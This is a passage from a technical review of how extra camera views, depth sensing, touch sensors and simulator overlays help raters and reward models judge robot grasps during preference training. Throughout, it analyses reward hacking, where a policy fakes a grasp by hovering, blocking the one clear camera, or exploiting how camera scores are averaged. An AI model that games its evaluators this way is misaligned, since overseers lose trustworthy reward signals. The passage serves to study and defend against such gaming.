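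On the hardest of the three ring paths, the gap between a person's count and the simulator's count was 21% smaller with the camera that faced the ring than with the fixed camera, and 25% smaller than with the camera that only centered the ring. People also agreed with each other more when the camera faced the ring. The standard deviation of their errors was 32% lower than with the fixed camera and 31% lower than with the centering camera.

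By these figures, the camera that only followed the ring did about 5% worse than the one that never moved. The advantage came from a line of sight through the gap, which also determines whether a camera can show a finger stopping short of a ball. This gain is larger than the 9% from adding a second camera, so aiming a camera well may help more than adding one, although the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

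Abdelaal and colleagues don't report a significance test for these differences, and they compare the cameras on only one path. Their measure also gives a perfect score to a person who misses three real touches and imagines three others, so it can't show whether the better camera reduced false positives. The simulator supplied the ring's exact position and orientation to aim the camera. On a physical robot, a vision system would have to estimate both.

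### What another view costs

Most research on the burden of extra views concerns telemanipulation, in which a person watches video to operate a robot arm from a distance. *Evaluating Camera Viewpoint Control in Telemanipulation* compared five camera arrangements on a cube-stacking task, and every participant used all five. One arrangement had three fixed cameras, two had two fixed cameras and a movable one, and two had only the movable camera. Each pair had one arrangement in which the operator controlled the movable camera and one in which a learned program did. The researchers recorded stacking success and time, asked about workload and usability, and measured blinks, pupils and eye movements.

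*Evaluating Camera Viewpoint Control in Telemanipulation* reports that using several cameras raised stacking success but was more demanding cognitively and visually. The movable cameras, especially the automatic ones, were easier to use. The study didn't test a single fixed camera, the setup in which the 2017 hand misled its raters, so it doesn't measure the effect of going from one fixed view to two.

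*Improving Freehand Placement for Grasping Virtual Objects via Dual View* compared one view with two as 30 people grasped virtual objects with their bare hands. The second view significantly improved their placement in depth, as expected from the geometry, but also made them significantly slower.

The layout of the views may also change the burden. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Control and Perception Interface Factors*, Ramos, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had thirteen people use a robot arm to guide a hot wire through a block of styrofoam, with two fixed cameras and one on its wrist. The participants compared two layouts. One showed a single camera view at a time, and the operator switched views by clicking on a 3D model of the scene. The other showed all three views in one window, with the active one enlarged.

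Operators reported less frustration with the shared window, by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Performance and the workload index from brain recordings didn't differ significantly, but this is weak evidence of no difference, because Ramos and colleagues calculated that a group this small would reliably show only very large effects. Operators also blinked less and had wider pupils with the shared window, which Ramos and colleagues interpret as greater attention and lower visual workload. That interpretation is open to doubt, because they also list pupil dilation as a sign of higher mental demand.

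Across the experiment's interfaces, operators paid little attention to the front camera and concentrated on the side and wrist views. Putting all the views in one window increased the share of time they spent on the front view. Collisions happened because operators lost track of the surroundings, even though the interface also included a 3D model meant to prevent this. An extra view adds little if raters don't look at it, and a policy could learn to fail in that view without losing any reward.

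The success rates of robot operators probably overstate what raters gain from another view. An operator uses the picture to decide the next movement, sees the result at once and can correct it, while a rater judges a finished clip and may never learn whether the judgment was right. The surgical experiment with the second internal camera found a 9% gain in counting errors, but trainees who practiced with two views were 57% more accurate in a later retention test than those who practiced with one. Findings about operators' workload may not fully apply to raters either, since raters don't have to steer anything while looking.

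Raters have less time, though. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a comparison took three to five seconds. At four seconds per comparison, a rater can make 900 in an hour. With a second camera, the rater has four videos to watch instead of two. If that doubled the time per comparison, which is a guess, the rater would make only 450 in an hour. The second view would still be worthwhile in the grasping case, because more comparisons from the blocked camera would only repeat the mistake. For a task that the first camera shows well, such as the backflip, it would mostly waste the rater's time.

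Showing raters the second view only when at least one clip in a pair looks like a success from the first would take less effort than always showing it. The extra effort would then go toward catching false positives. Nobody seems to have tested this with human raters.

### One view against several in preference training

No published experiment appears to compare a policy trained on people's judgments of one view with a policy trained on their judgments of several. OpenAI added white lines to the video and didn't report trying another camera. The case for extra angles in preference training therefore rests on the geometry and on the studies above, which didn't train policies.

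That gap matters because those studies tested people on a fixed set of pictures or recordings, whereas the mix of clips changes as a policy trains. Even if a side view exposes 95% of the fakes in a test set, most of the fakes produced later in training could resemble the 5% it misses. If raters are as trusting as Sundberg and colleagues' results suggest, they would approve most of those.

A useful experiment would train on the same grasping task with one view and with two, and use the simulator's record of contact and lifting to find out how many approved grasps were real. It would have to measure false positives late in training as well as early. It should also give both groups of raters the same number of hours instead of the same number of comparisons, so that the results account for the extra time it takes to look at a second view.

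## Extra camera angles for learned reward models

Raters' judgments reach the policy only through the reward model, which scores nearly all of the policy's behavior in their place. If raters watch two cameras but the reward model receives images from only one, much of what raters saw on the second camera never reaches the policy.

Suppose raters with both views always prefer a real grasp to a hovering hand, and the two look identical from the front. A reward model with only the front view must give both the same total reward, so it predicts a 50% preference between them however many labels it gets. That total reflects the mix of real grasps and hovering among clips that look held from the front. Say 80% of those clips are real grasps, and raters rank a visible partial success below a real grasp but above hovering. Raters then prefer the clips that look held to the partial success in 80% of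 comparisons, and the best fit puts their total higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The policy gets this higher reward even when the hand is only hovering.

More labels help here, unlike when the raters themselves are fooled. As the policy hovers more often, raters reject the picture more often and its total falls. But the total also falls for real grasps, so training may then produce only the partial success.

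If the reward model receives the positions of the hand and ball directly, as it may have in the 2017 grasping experiment, better labels may be enough. A reward model that works from video also needs the second camera's footage as input.

For the studies below, engineers either trained reward models on recordings labeled with task progress or used a general vision-language model unchanged. None of these models learned from raters' comparisons, so the results show whether more views improve a model's judgments, but not how faithfully it would copy a rater's.

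### The same judge with one view and with several

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Robo-Dopamine*. They trained a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of video to estimate how far a manipulation task has progressed. The model receives a task description and images of the start, the goal and two moments to compare. If the robot gets closer to the goal between those moments, the correct output is the share of the remaining distance it covered. For example, going from 40% to 70% complete covers half of the remaining 60%, so the correct output is 0.5. If the robot loses ground, the output is negative and gives the share of earlier progress lost.

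Tan and colleagues then recorded 60 attempts by real robots at each of three tasks: stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. For each task, 20 attempts succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 20 failed. The model judged 151 of the 180 attempts correctly (83.9%) with one view and 167 (92.8%) with several, so errors fell from 29 to 13. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the two sets of judgments as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The totals don't show how many of the errors were false positives.

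The gain was smaller on an easier problem, putting shuffled video frames back in order. Averaged over seven datasets, the rank correlation with the true order rose from about 0.91 to about 0.95. The correlation didn't change on the one dataset of first-person video, presumably because those recordings use only one camera.

Tan and colleagues also tested two earlier single-view reward models, and both scored below 40%. They attribute the low scores mainly to occlusion, such as a hand covering the block during stacking. But their own model scored 83.9% with one view, so occlusion can't explain most of the earlier models' failure.

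The extra views' contribution to the trained policies is less clear. Policies trained with the complete system succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on eight real tasks, compared with 68.0% for a method that rewarded only final success, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained with the single-view model. The system also marks a task complete when its own progress estimate reaches 95%, so an overestimate can trigger the final reward. Tan and colleagues prove that their extra rewards for progress don't change which policy is best, but the proof counts a task as successful whenever the system marks it complete.

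### Checking forward against backward estimates

During training, a policy reaches states that were not in the reward model's training data. The model may score some of these states too highly, and the policy will then learn to reach them, which is a form of reward hacking. Tan and colleagues added an optional check to limit this. The model estimates progress both forward from the start image and backward from the goal image, and the two estimates tend to agree in familiar states but diverge in unfamiliar ones.

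The check turns the disagreement into a weight, w. With M for the mean of F and B, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

w = exp(−α × (|B − F| / M)²),

new progress = old progress + (w / 2) × (M − old progress + step).

Here α sets how strict the check is, and "step" is the gain the model estimates since the previous moment. Suppose the old progress is 0.3, the step is 0.3, and F and B are both 0.6. Then w is 1 and the new progress is 0.6. If F is instead 0.9 and B is 0.3, their mean is still 0.6, but with α = 1, w drops to 0.37 and progress rises only to 0.41.

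The check seems much weaker against occlusion. Seen from the front, a hand hovering in front of the ball looks like the goal image. Nearly everything has changed since the start image and almost nothing in the goal image is missing, so both estimates come out high. They match even though both are wrong. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) describes a related fault in vision-language models that estimate distances. Their answers can stay the same across viewpoints and still get the geometry wrong.

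*Robo-Dopamine* calls its combination of estimates "multi-perspective", but the perspectives are reference points in time, not cameras. On a subset of tasks, policy success fell from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0% when the method used a single estimate instead of the average of three. This supports averaging but doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement check.

### Combining separate scores

A simpler way to use several cameras is to score each image separately and then combine the scores. *RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) does this for a simulated arm that picks up a cube. A vision-language model scores how well the image from each of six fixed cameras matches a short description of the current stage, such as a gripper pinching a red cube. The reward is based on the unweighted mean of the six scores. In one frame shown in the paper, the scores differ substantially, although all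 six cameras recorded the same instant.

In two sample episodes, the mean was smoother than the score from a single wide view. That makes learning easier, but a smooth score can still be wrong, since several blocked cameras can be consistently wrong at the same time. The training results also don't establish how much the extra cameras help. The full system, which used a separate description for each of three stages, reached about 98% success, while versions with one description for the whole task failed with both one camera and six. The comparison lacks a version with three descriptions and one camera, which would show what the other five cameras add. The policy also received a bonus when the simulator's own record showed that the arm had lifted the cube, so its success isn't evidence that the averaged scores alone would be enough to prevent the policy from faking a lift.

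Six cameras may also provide fewer than six independent views. The wide and close-up cameras in *RMTL* point at the cube from directions that differ by only 3 degrees horizontally and 11 degrees vertically. A gripper that blocks one camera will often block the other, and both views count toward the mean.

The rule for combining camera scores affects how much reward a faked grasp gets. Suppose a reward model scores a grasp from 0 to 1 on each of six camera views, and a faked grasp scores 0.9 on the five blocked views and 0.1 on the clear one. The mean is (5 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 6, or about 0.77, which is higher than the mean for a visible partial success that scores 0.6 on every view. It can also be higher than the average for real attempts, which is 0.72 if one attempt in five ends in a drop that scores 0 and the rest score 0.9. The median is worse than the mean because it ignores the low score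 from the clear view and gives the fake 0.9.

Taking the minimum correctly gives the fake grasp a low score of 0.1, but it can also give a real grasp 0.1. Suppose five cameras have a clear view of a real grasp and each gives 0.9, while glare lowers the sixth camera's score to 0.1. These are the same six scores as for the fake, so the mean is again 0.77 and the minimum is 0.1. Any rule that uses only the scores and treats the cameras alike will therefore give both grasps the same result.

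Taking the minimum underrates real grasps more often as the number of cameras grows. If each of six cameras independently misreads 5% of real grasps as 0.1, about 26% of real grasps get at least one such score. The average reward for a real grasp is then 0.69 under the minimum, compared with 0.86 under the mean. A camera that gives everything a low score is worse, because the minimum would then hardly distinguish success from failure.

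Weighting by visibility takes a weighted mean across the cameras, where each camera's weight depends on how well it can see the relevant part of the scene. The table uses a weight of 1 for a clear view and 0.05 for one that is blocked or has glare.

| Situation | Mean | Minimum | Weighted by visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake: five blocked views, one clear | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Real grasp: five clear views, one with glare | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
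| Fake: all six views blocked | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last row shows that if every camera has the same low weight, the weights cancel out and the fake scores as well as a real grasp. A policy can then raise its reward by blocking the one camera that still has a clear view. One remedy would be to withhold reward when the total visibility is too low, which would serve the same purpose as the rater's "can't tell" button. But this would also penalize real grasps that no camera shows clearly.

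Someone also has to measure how much of the relevant detail is visible. A camera may capture 90% of the ball but miss the millimeter gap between the finger and the surface.

Measurements suggest that these problems occur in practice. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of combining views with Robometer, the model that scored opening the wrong drawer close to a success. On a simulated task of picking up a cube, the best of five cameras did better alone than the average of all five, with a correlation of 0.788 compared with 0.501. Averaging the best camera with the worst gave 0.434. On a task of inserting a peg, weighting views by visibility did worse than weighting them equally, with 0.646 compared with 0.743. The cube test used only 30 recorded attempts, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

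### Processing the views together

Tu and colleagues therefore retrained Robometer to process both cameras' images before producing a score. Images from the same instant can influence each other inside the model, so a gap visible from the side can change how the model interprets the front image. When the cameras' scores are averaged instead, the side camera can only lower the final score.

The model also receives the line of sight for each small patch of each image. If the camera is at position c and the line points in direction d, the model gets d and the moment m = c × d, where × is the vector cross product. For lines from two cameras, the quantity

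d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂

is zero exactly when the lines cross or are parallel. A nonzero value means that the two patches can't show the same point, but zero doesn't prove that they do. In the earlier example with a front and a side camera, both cameras are level with the ball. Any two lines of sight at that height therefore give zero, even if one leads to the thumb and the other to a finger.

In the real-robot test, Tu and colleagues used one fixed camera and one wrist camera on three tasks with cups. They measured how well the model ordered the moments of a clip by progress, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of moments in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

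| Input to the model | Rank correlation | Average error in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 0.849 | 0.104 |
| Wrist camera | 0.844 | 0.107 |
| Both, scores averaged | 0.869 | 0.103 |
| Both, processed together with camera geometry | 0.892 | 0.081 |

Averaging improved the ordering a little but barely changed the size of the error. Joint processing cut the error by about 21% compared with averaging, and by 41–69% in simulation. In three of four groups of camera positions on a simulated cube-stacking task, averaging in a second camera made the error slightly larger than with one camera.

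In simulation, most of the benefit seems to come from letting the views interact rather than from adding the cameras' lines of sight. In a two-camera model that already processed its views together, adding the lines of sight reduced the error by a further 10–14%. They helped more with a single camera, reducing the error by 14–27% on the cube-picking task. Using them requires engineers to know each camera's position and orientation, and Tu and colleagues haven't established how much a calibration error would hurt.

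A bigger limitation for judging fakes is the lack of failures in the data. The real recordings are all successful demonstrations, labeled as if progress rose steadily with time. Tu and colleagues made harder test clips by playing demonstrations backward, freezing them or making them step back. The simulated cube-picking data did include failed attempts, but without progress labels. The model may therefore never have had to learn that an attempt has failed when it looks successful from the front but the side view shows a gap. Tu and colleagues also haven't trained a policy on the model's scores, and they ran each training comparison only once.

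Engineers could check for this weakness before training a policy by having the reward model score the front video of a fake grasp twice, first with its own side video and then with the side video of a real grasp that looks the same from the front. If the score hardly changes, the model isn't using the side camera.

### Whether general models can connect the views

A general vision-language model can accept several images at once, so engineers would not need the special training. But the model has to identify which parts of the images show the same object and what to conclude when the images differ.

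*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called MV-RoboBench. It has 1,708 five-option multiple-choice questions about robot scenes recorded by several cameras. GPT-5 did best of the models, with 56.4%, and is also first on the project's online leaderboard. Random choice scored 19.7% and people scored 91.0%, although people can be overconfident even with two views of a grasp.

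Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the skill. GPT-5 scored 82.4% on whether objects keep consistent positions in three dimensions, but only 29.0% on finding the same object in two views, compared with 95.0% for people. A judge needs to match objects across views to tell whether the finger beside the ball in one picture is the finger in front of it in the other. The second view did help GPT-5 somewhat, since removing it lowered the model's score on judging distances by about 19%.

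Newer models show a similar split. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on pairs of photographs of everyday scenes. When asked which of two objects was closer to a third, GPT-5.5 was right 92.7% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 89.7%. Both did much worse at counting objects when each photograph showed some that the other didn't. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 38.5%, from 70.0% when both photographs showed the same objects, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell to 50.0% from 81.5%.

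The consistency test by Suhas and colleagues gives the most relevant result for catching fakes. They used an image generator to add something to one photograph of a pair. The two pictures contradict each other only if the other camera should have seen the addition too. GPT-5.5 told contradictory pairs from consistent ones 54.3% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Two of the smaller models called every pair consistent. In the grasping case, a model that did the same could accept the front view's apparent success and treat the gap in the side view as a harmless difference in viewpoint. The photographs show no robots or motion, so the result may not fully apply to video of a grasp.

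Google offers models that judge robot tasks from several cameras, but its published results don't show how much the extra cameras help. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports separate tests of success detection with one view and with several, and warns that the results aren't comparable because the tests use different examples. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the successor model places video frames in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time. Many of its mistakes may be off by only one fifth, but a reward for grasping has to distinguish states that are much closer together than a fifth of the task.

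Targeted training can improve some of these skills considerably. In *Learning Multi-View Spatial Reasoning from Cross-View Relations*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on about 100,000 questions that require comparing views, some of them from robot recordings. Its overall score on new questions rose from 36.8% to 68.1%, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5 and 83.9% for people. Its score on spotting which view marks a point in the wrong place rose from 23.1% to 84.9%, close to the human score of 88.5%.

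However, the trained model's score for spotting a picture taken at a different moment from the others fell from 45.3% to 41.2%, while people scored 77.1%. A reward model with several cameras also needs this skill. If one camera's video lags by half a second, it may show the hand still short of the ball after the hand has closed around it, and a real grasp will look fake.

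## Depth and contact sensors

Even with many camera views of a hand grasping a ball, the rater has to judge distance and contact from flat images. A depth camera measures distance directly, and sensors in the hand measure touch and force. Depth readings can show that the hand is hovering far from the ball, but a touch sensor is usually needed to show that it stopped a millimeter short.

### How a depth camera measures distance

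Many depth cameras are really two cameras mounted a few centimeters apart. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts sideways from one to the other. The shift, called the disparity, is

d = f × b / Z,

where b is the distance between the cameras and Z is the distance to the point. With f = 800 pixels and b = 5 cm, the center of the ball at 100 cm shifts by 40 pixels and the finger hovering at 75 cm shifts by about 53. Side-by-side cameras are a poor choice for a rater who compares two pictures by eye, but software can measure the shift to a fraction of a pixel. An error of a quarter of a pixel puts the ball about 0.6 cm off at 100 cm, and about 2.5 cm off at 200 cm. That is easily good enough to expose a hand 25 cm short of the ball. A gap of 1 mm along the line of sight changes the shift by only 0.04 pixels, so the camera would miss it.

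Time-of-flight cameras send out light and time its return. The light returns about 1.7 billionths of a second sooner from a finger that is 25 cm closer.

Both methods measure along lines of sight, so a palm that covers the ball still hides it.

### Showing depth to a rater

The simplest display is a depth map, an image in which color stands for distance. Its usefulness depends on the color scale. If 256 colors cover 5 meters, each covers about 2 cm, and the 25 cm between the hovering finger and the ball spans only 13 neighboring colors, a difference that a rater in a hurry could miss. If the same colors cover only the 40 cm around the ball, the gap spans 160 of them.

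A point cloud converts each pixel to a point in space by reversing the camera's formula, using X = xZ / f and Y = yZ / f. The gripping finger and the hovering finger both had their outer edge at x = 32 in the image, but their distances are 100 cm and 75 cm, so the edges are at X = 4 cm and X = 3 cm. A rater who turns the cloud sideways sees the space between the hovering hand and the ball.

The rotated point cloud contains only the surfaces the camera saw, so if the palm covers the ball, the cloud has no points behind the hand. This gap gives the rater a good reason to click "can't tell", which the ordinary video didn't provide.

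A stereo display shows each eye the picture from a different camera, and the viewer's brain matches the two pictures. This is the most natural way to see depth, but it requires special glasses, a special screen or a headset.

### Shiny, clear and thin objects

Stereo matching fails when a point doesn't look the same to both cameras. On a mirror-like surface, each camera sees a reflection of a different part of the room. In the simulated images made for *Reflection-Robust 6DoF Object Tracking with Light Fields* (2026), depth readings got worse as objects became more reflective, because the software could no longer find a clear best match. Blank surfaces are also hard to match, because every patch looks like its neighbors. Many depth cameras therefore project a pattern of infrared dots to give the software something to match.

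Clear objects can be more misleading because some of the wrong readings look valid. Fu, Shao and colleagues explain in *MIR-Depth* (2026) that glare on a clear cup leaves holes in the depth image, while light bending through the cup can make the camera measure the distance to the background instead. A rater might then see fingers closed around empty space and reject a real grasp. Both time-of-flight cameras tested in *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (2022) also gave wrong distances for reflective and transparent objects.

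Thin objects and edges cause errors because one pixel can receive light from both a finger and the table behind it. A time-of-flight camera may then report a distance between the two. *Probabilistic RGB-D Odometry based on Points, Lines and Planes Under Depth Uncertainty* (2017) lists this error, known as a flying pixel, among the weaknesses of time-of-flight sensing. In a point cloud, flying pixels look like specks floating between the two surfaces, and a thin wire may show up as little more than these specks. These errors matter to a rater because contact would show at the edge of the finger.

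Engineers can fill in bad depth readings with a learned model. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one to estimate missing distances from the color picture and the remaining depth readings, and used it to help a robot hand grasp clear glassware and shiny bowls. A good estimate is more useful to a robot than a missing reading because the robot has to act, whereas a rater can decline to judge. An estimate that relies on the color picture may also repeat the mistake that the depth reading was supposed to correct, so it seems safer to show raters where readings are missing.

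None of these errors need arise in a simulator, where software can compute the exact distance for every pixel. They matter for physical robots.

### Whether seeing in depth helps people

Most of the measurements come from people who controlled something while looking at a stereo display. *Multimodal Interfaces for Effective Teleoperation* (Triantafyllidis, McGreavy and colleagues, 2020) tested 25 people who used a simulated robot hand to move cubes, cylinders and spheres to a target. They succeeded in 39–51% of trials on a flat monitor, depending on whether they also got sound or vibration, and in 96–99% with a stereo headset. The average distance from the target fell from 16–19 cm to about 2 cm. The headset also filled more of the person's view and probably let them look around by moving their head, so stereo may account for only part of the improvement.

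*Monoscopic vs. Stereoscopic Views and Display Types* (2021) isolates the effect of stereo better, because people drove a vehicle remotely using a headset both with and without stereo. Stereo significantly reduced collisions but not completion time.

A 3D display may improve only some of the judgments raters make. *A Comparative Study of Generic Visual Components* (El Boghdady, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) tested separate visual skills in 24 medical students, using 2D and 3D displays like those in keyhole surgery. When the students had to touch small hanging balls with an instrument, they made significantly more errors in 2D, often by reaching too far. The 3D display had a borderline benefit for comparing volumes and no significant benefit for judging distance, area, angle or curvature. Many of those tests used flat shapes or lengths for which depth hardly matters, so they are weaker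 evidence against 3D displays for raters than they seem. Touching the hanging balls is closer to grasping, but the students could move the instrument and watch what happened, which a rater can't do.

The surgical evidence is mixed. *Must Clinics Replace 2D by 3D Environments* cites a 2016 review of 31 randomized studies, mostly in simulated settings. Operating times were significantly shorter with 3D in 71% of the studies, and there were fewer errors in 63%. But in *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors*, a trial with eleven specialist surgeons and 112 patients, the error totals for the two displays were 47 and 45. Only the difficult operations were significantly faster in 3D, taking about 18 minutes instead of 30.

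McIntire, Havig and Geiselman (2012), in *What is 3D good for?*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that stereo may add little when the picture contains other strong clues to depth. They also estimated that eyestrain, headache, nausea and similar symptoms may affect as many as 25–50% of people, which is a serious drawback for someone who rates clips for hours. Some people get no benefit from stereo. Watamaniuk, McIntire and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Normal Stereopsis Does Not Ensure a Performance Benefit*, found that a few viewers with normal stereo vision had trouble with depth tasks on stereo displays, and one did worse when the display added stereo cues. A project could test its raters on clips with known outcomes and give a point cloud to those who do badly with stereo.

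### What sensors in the hand report

A force sensor at the wrist measures the total push or pull between the arm and whatever the hand touches. After software subtracts the hand's weight, a lifted 100 g ball shows up as a downward pull of about 1 newton (N). A position sensor in the gripper's motor gives the distance between the fingers, which should stop about 6 cm apart when they close on a 6 cm ball and meet if nothing is between them.

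Touch sensors sit in the fingertips. One well-known design, GelSight, puts a small camera behind a soft gel with a reflective coating. The gel takes the shape of whatever presses on it, colored lights make the dents visible, and the camera films them. The camera can cover 24 by 18 mm with 1280 × 960 pixels, or about 0.02 mm per pixel. The object may be slipping if the contact area shrinks, the gel stretches, or the object's texture moves across the image.

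The simplest way to show touch to raters would be a light beside the video for each finger, which turns on when the force passes a threshold. Raters can notice a light even in a comparison that lasts a few seconds, but it doesn't show how hard the finger presses. A graph of force over time would show a grip weakening during the lift, but raters would have to look away from the video to follow it. The gripper width could appear as a bar with a mark at the object's known size.

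In the earlier four-outcome example, finger lights would expose the fake that stops a millimeter short of the ball, which both cameras missed.

### How much touch adds to sight

The classic measurement is in *The Feeling of Success* (Calandra, Owens and colleagues, 2017). A robot with a GelSight sensor on each of its two fingers made 9,269 grasps of 106 objects. The researchers trained neural networks to predict, after the fingers closed but before the lift, whether the gripper would still hold the object two seconds after the lift. They tested the networks on objects left out of training.

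| Input to the network | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Color pictures | 68.8% |
| Depth images from the same viewpoint | 73.2% |
| Touch | 75.6% |
| Color pictures and touch | 77.8% |

The chance level was 61.8%. Replacing color with depth improved accuracy about half as much as adding touch did. When the robot used the predictions to decide whether to lift, it succeeded in 94% of lifts with vision and touch and 80% with vision alone. The vision-only network sometimes approved a lift when one finger wasn't touching the object, and the network with touch never did. However, Calandra and colleagues labeled most outcomes with a classifier that read the same touch sensors after the lift, which may have favored touch somewhat.

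Calandra's current group has repeated the test with a four-fingered hand, 10,000 grasps and 200 objects. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.56% correct predictions from video and joint positions, and 83.55% with touch added. On 20 new objects, the robot succeeded in 82.0% of lifts when the predictor had touch and 71.5% when it didn't. The predictor also refused some attempts. If refusals count as failures, the success rates fall to 59.2% with touch and 54.8% without, which narrows the gap.

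Joint positions, the four-fingered hand's equivalent of gripper width, gave 79.99% on their own, so adding video brought no improvement. A hand that closes too far around an object is apparently already a strong sign of a bad grasp.

These experiments also suggest that a simple contact light would lose much of the benefit of touch. When Nakahara and colleagues reduced each touch image to its average color, the benefit disappeared, but images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels kept most of it. They also tried a rule that approves a grasp if the thumb and at least one other finger touch something, which was right 73.07% of the time. Grasps with no detected contact succeeded 6.9% of the time and grasps with all four fingertips in contact 76.8%, so a rater who saw all four contact lights on would still have seen a failed grasp almost one time in four. Detail may matter less for simpler hands. In *The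 Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp* (2025), a two-finger gripper didn't seem to need fine spatial detail, and the direction of the overall contact force was more informative.

Touch sensing is most valuable when cameras can't see the contact. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), robots with touch sensors but no wrist camera retrieved an object from an opaque bag in 81.7% of trials, compared with 50.0% for robots with a wrist camera but no touch sensors. Both had other cameras. Jiang, Dominguez and Seita (2026) found a similar pattern for grasping in clutter in *When Does Touch Matter?*. A policy with vision, touch and force succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 14 for a vision-only policy. In the three most confined scenes, the policy with all three succeeded in all 15 trials and the vision-only policy in 6.

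In all of these experiments, a network or a robot used the touch readings, so the results don't show how well a person would read them from a screen.

### What people learn from feeling a grasp

Some evidence suggests that people can judge grasps by eye, and that they judge them better after feeling them. Maiello, Schepko and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Can Visually Judge Grasp Quality and Refine Their Judgments*, showed 21 people objects built from wooden and brass cubes. Each object had two marked grasps, one of them better according to a model of comfort, grip size, balance and visibility. People first imagined both grasps and chose the one they thought was better, then carried out both and chose again. Their accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing when they judged by sight, and 25 to 33 points above it after grasping (95% intervals).

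So feeling the grasp seemed to refine the judgment, but people also saw their own hands move. To separate the two, the researchers took six objects that people had been unable to judge better than chance by sight, and showed 25 other people videos of someone else grasping them. This new group was also at chance after only looking at the objects, but scored 10 to 26 points above chance after watching the videos and 15 to 29 points above chance after grasping the objects themselves. The scores after watching and after grasping didn't differ significantly. The videos contained clues such as a slow lift or a wobbling object.

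This is encouraging for raters who work from video. If the video clearly shows the lift, they may learn little more from a touch display. But every grasp in the experiment was real, and the camera filmed from roughly the grasping person's viewpoint. Maiello and colleagues didn't test whether people can tell a real grasp from a hand that only appears to hold the object, which is where a touch reading should help most.

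### Contact without a grasp

A touch reading means only that something is pressing on the sensor. If the hand pushes the ball down against the table, the sensors register contact even though the hand couldn't lift it. A wrist force sensor can detect this, because the table pushes the hand up, whereas a held ball pulls it down. Fingers can also press on each other, so a clenched fist could look like a firm grip. To correct for this, Nakahara and colleagues discarded contacts when a 3D model of the hand put the fingertip within 5 mm of another finger.

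Gripper width has the same kind of weakness, because an empty gripper that jams with its fingers 6 cm apart gives the same reading as one holding the ball.

The threshold for a contact light is also hard to set. Two opposing fingers that each press with force N can support at most 2μN by friction, where μ is the friction coefficient. The 100 g ball weighs 0.98 N, so with μ = 0.5 each finger must press with at least 0.98 N. A light that turns on at 0.1 N, to avoid missing gentle contact, would come on at about a tenth of the force needed to hold the ball. Even the trained predictor in *Tactile Model O* (2019), which used touch readings from a three-fingered hand, approved 18% of the grasps that failed while recognizing 98% of the good ones.

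Combining sensors removes many of these errors, because a behavior that passes one sensor's check often fails another's. For example, a display could show whether each finger presses with at least 1 N, whether the fingers are 5.8 to 6.2 cm apart, and whether the ball is at least 5 cm above the table after the lift.

| Behavior | Contact | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grasp and lift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
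| Fingers stop 1 mm short on each side | No | Yes | No |
| Hand pushes the ball against the table from above | Yes | No | No |
| Empty gripper jams 6 cm open | No | Yes | No |
| Fingers brush the ball with 0.1 N | No | Yes | No |
| Fingers squeeze the ball but don't lift it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ball rests on the back of a closed hand | No | No | Yes |
| Weak grip and slow lift | Yes | Yes | Yes |

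This check depends heavily on the height reading, which usually comes from a camera. Nakahara and colleagues labeled their grasps automatically, mainly by using a depth camera to check whether the object had risen at least 5 cm. This method mislabeled 415 of 5,288 failures (about 8%) as successes. The width limits can cause the opposite error by rejecting a good grip on a soft ball that compresses.

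The weak grip in the last row passes even if every sensor is accurate. If each finger presses with 1.05 N, the grip is strong enough to raise the ball slowly and hold it still while the display takes its readings. If the arm then accelerates upward at 2 meters per second squared to put the ball on a shelf, each finger needs about 1.18 N, and the ball slips out. A contact threshold of 2 N would catch this case, but with a slicker ball (μ = 0.2), a grip of 2.5 N would pass the threshold and fail in the same way. The sensors measure how hard the fingers press, not how slippery the ball is. Something similar may have happened with the three heaviest objects in the tests by Nakahara and colleagues, where only 40–60% of lifts succeeded even though the predictor had approved the grasp. Holding the ball still for longer wouldn't expose the weak grip, so the clip would have to include the movement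 the task requires, at its normal speed.

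## Simulator state drawn on the rater's screen

A simulator stores the ball's weight, the position of every finger, the force at every contact and the friction coefficient, which the hand's sensors couldn't measure. Engineers can overlay any of these values on the rater's video. The hand can't block them, because software reads them from memory instead of from a camera.

### From the simulator's memory to the screen

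For each video frame, the software reads every object's pose (its position and orientation) and a list of the points where objects touch. The designer decides which of these values to show and how. A contact could appear as a colored dot on the fingertip, a gap as a line labeled with its length, and height as a shadow on the table directly below the object. The software then uses the earlier camera formula to place each mark in the picture. Saito, Wake and colleagues (2021), in *Contact Web Status Presentation for Freehand Grasping in MR-based Robot-teaching*, designed contact cues for people who grasp virtual objects, where depth is hard to judge and the hand feels nothing.

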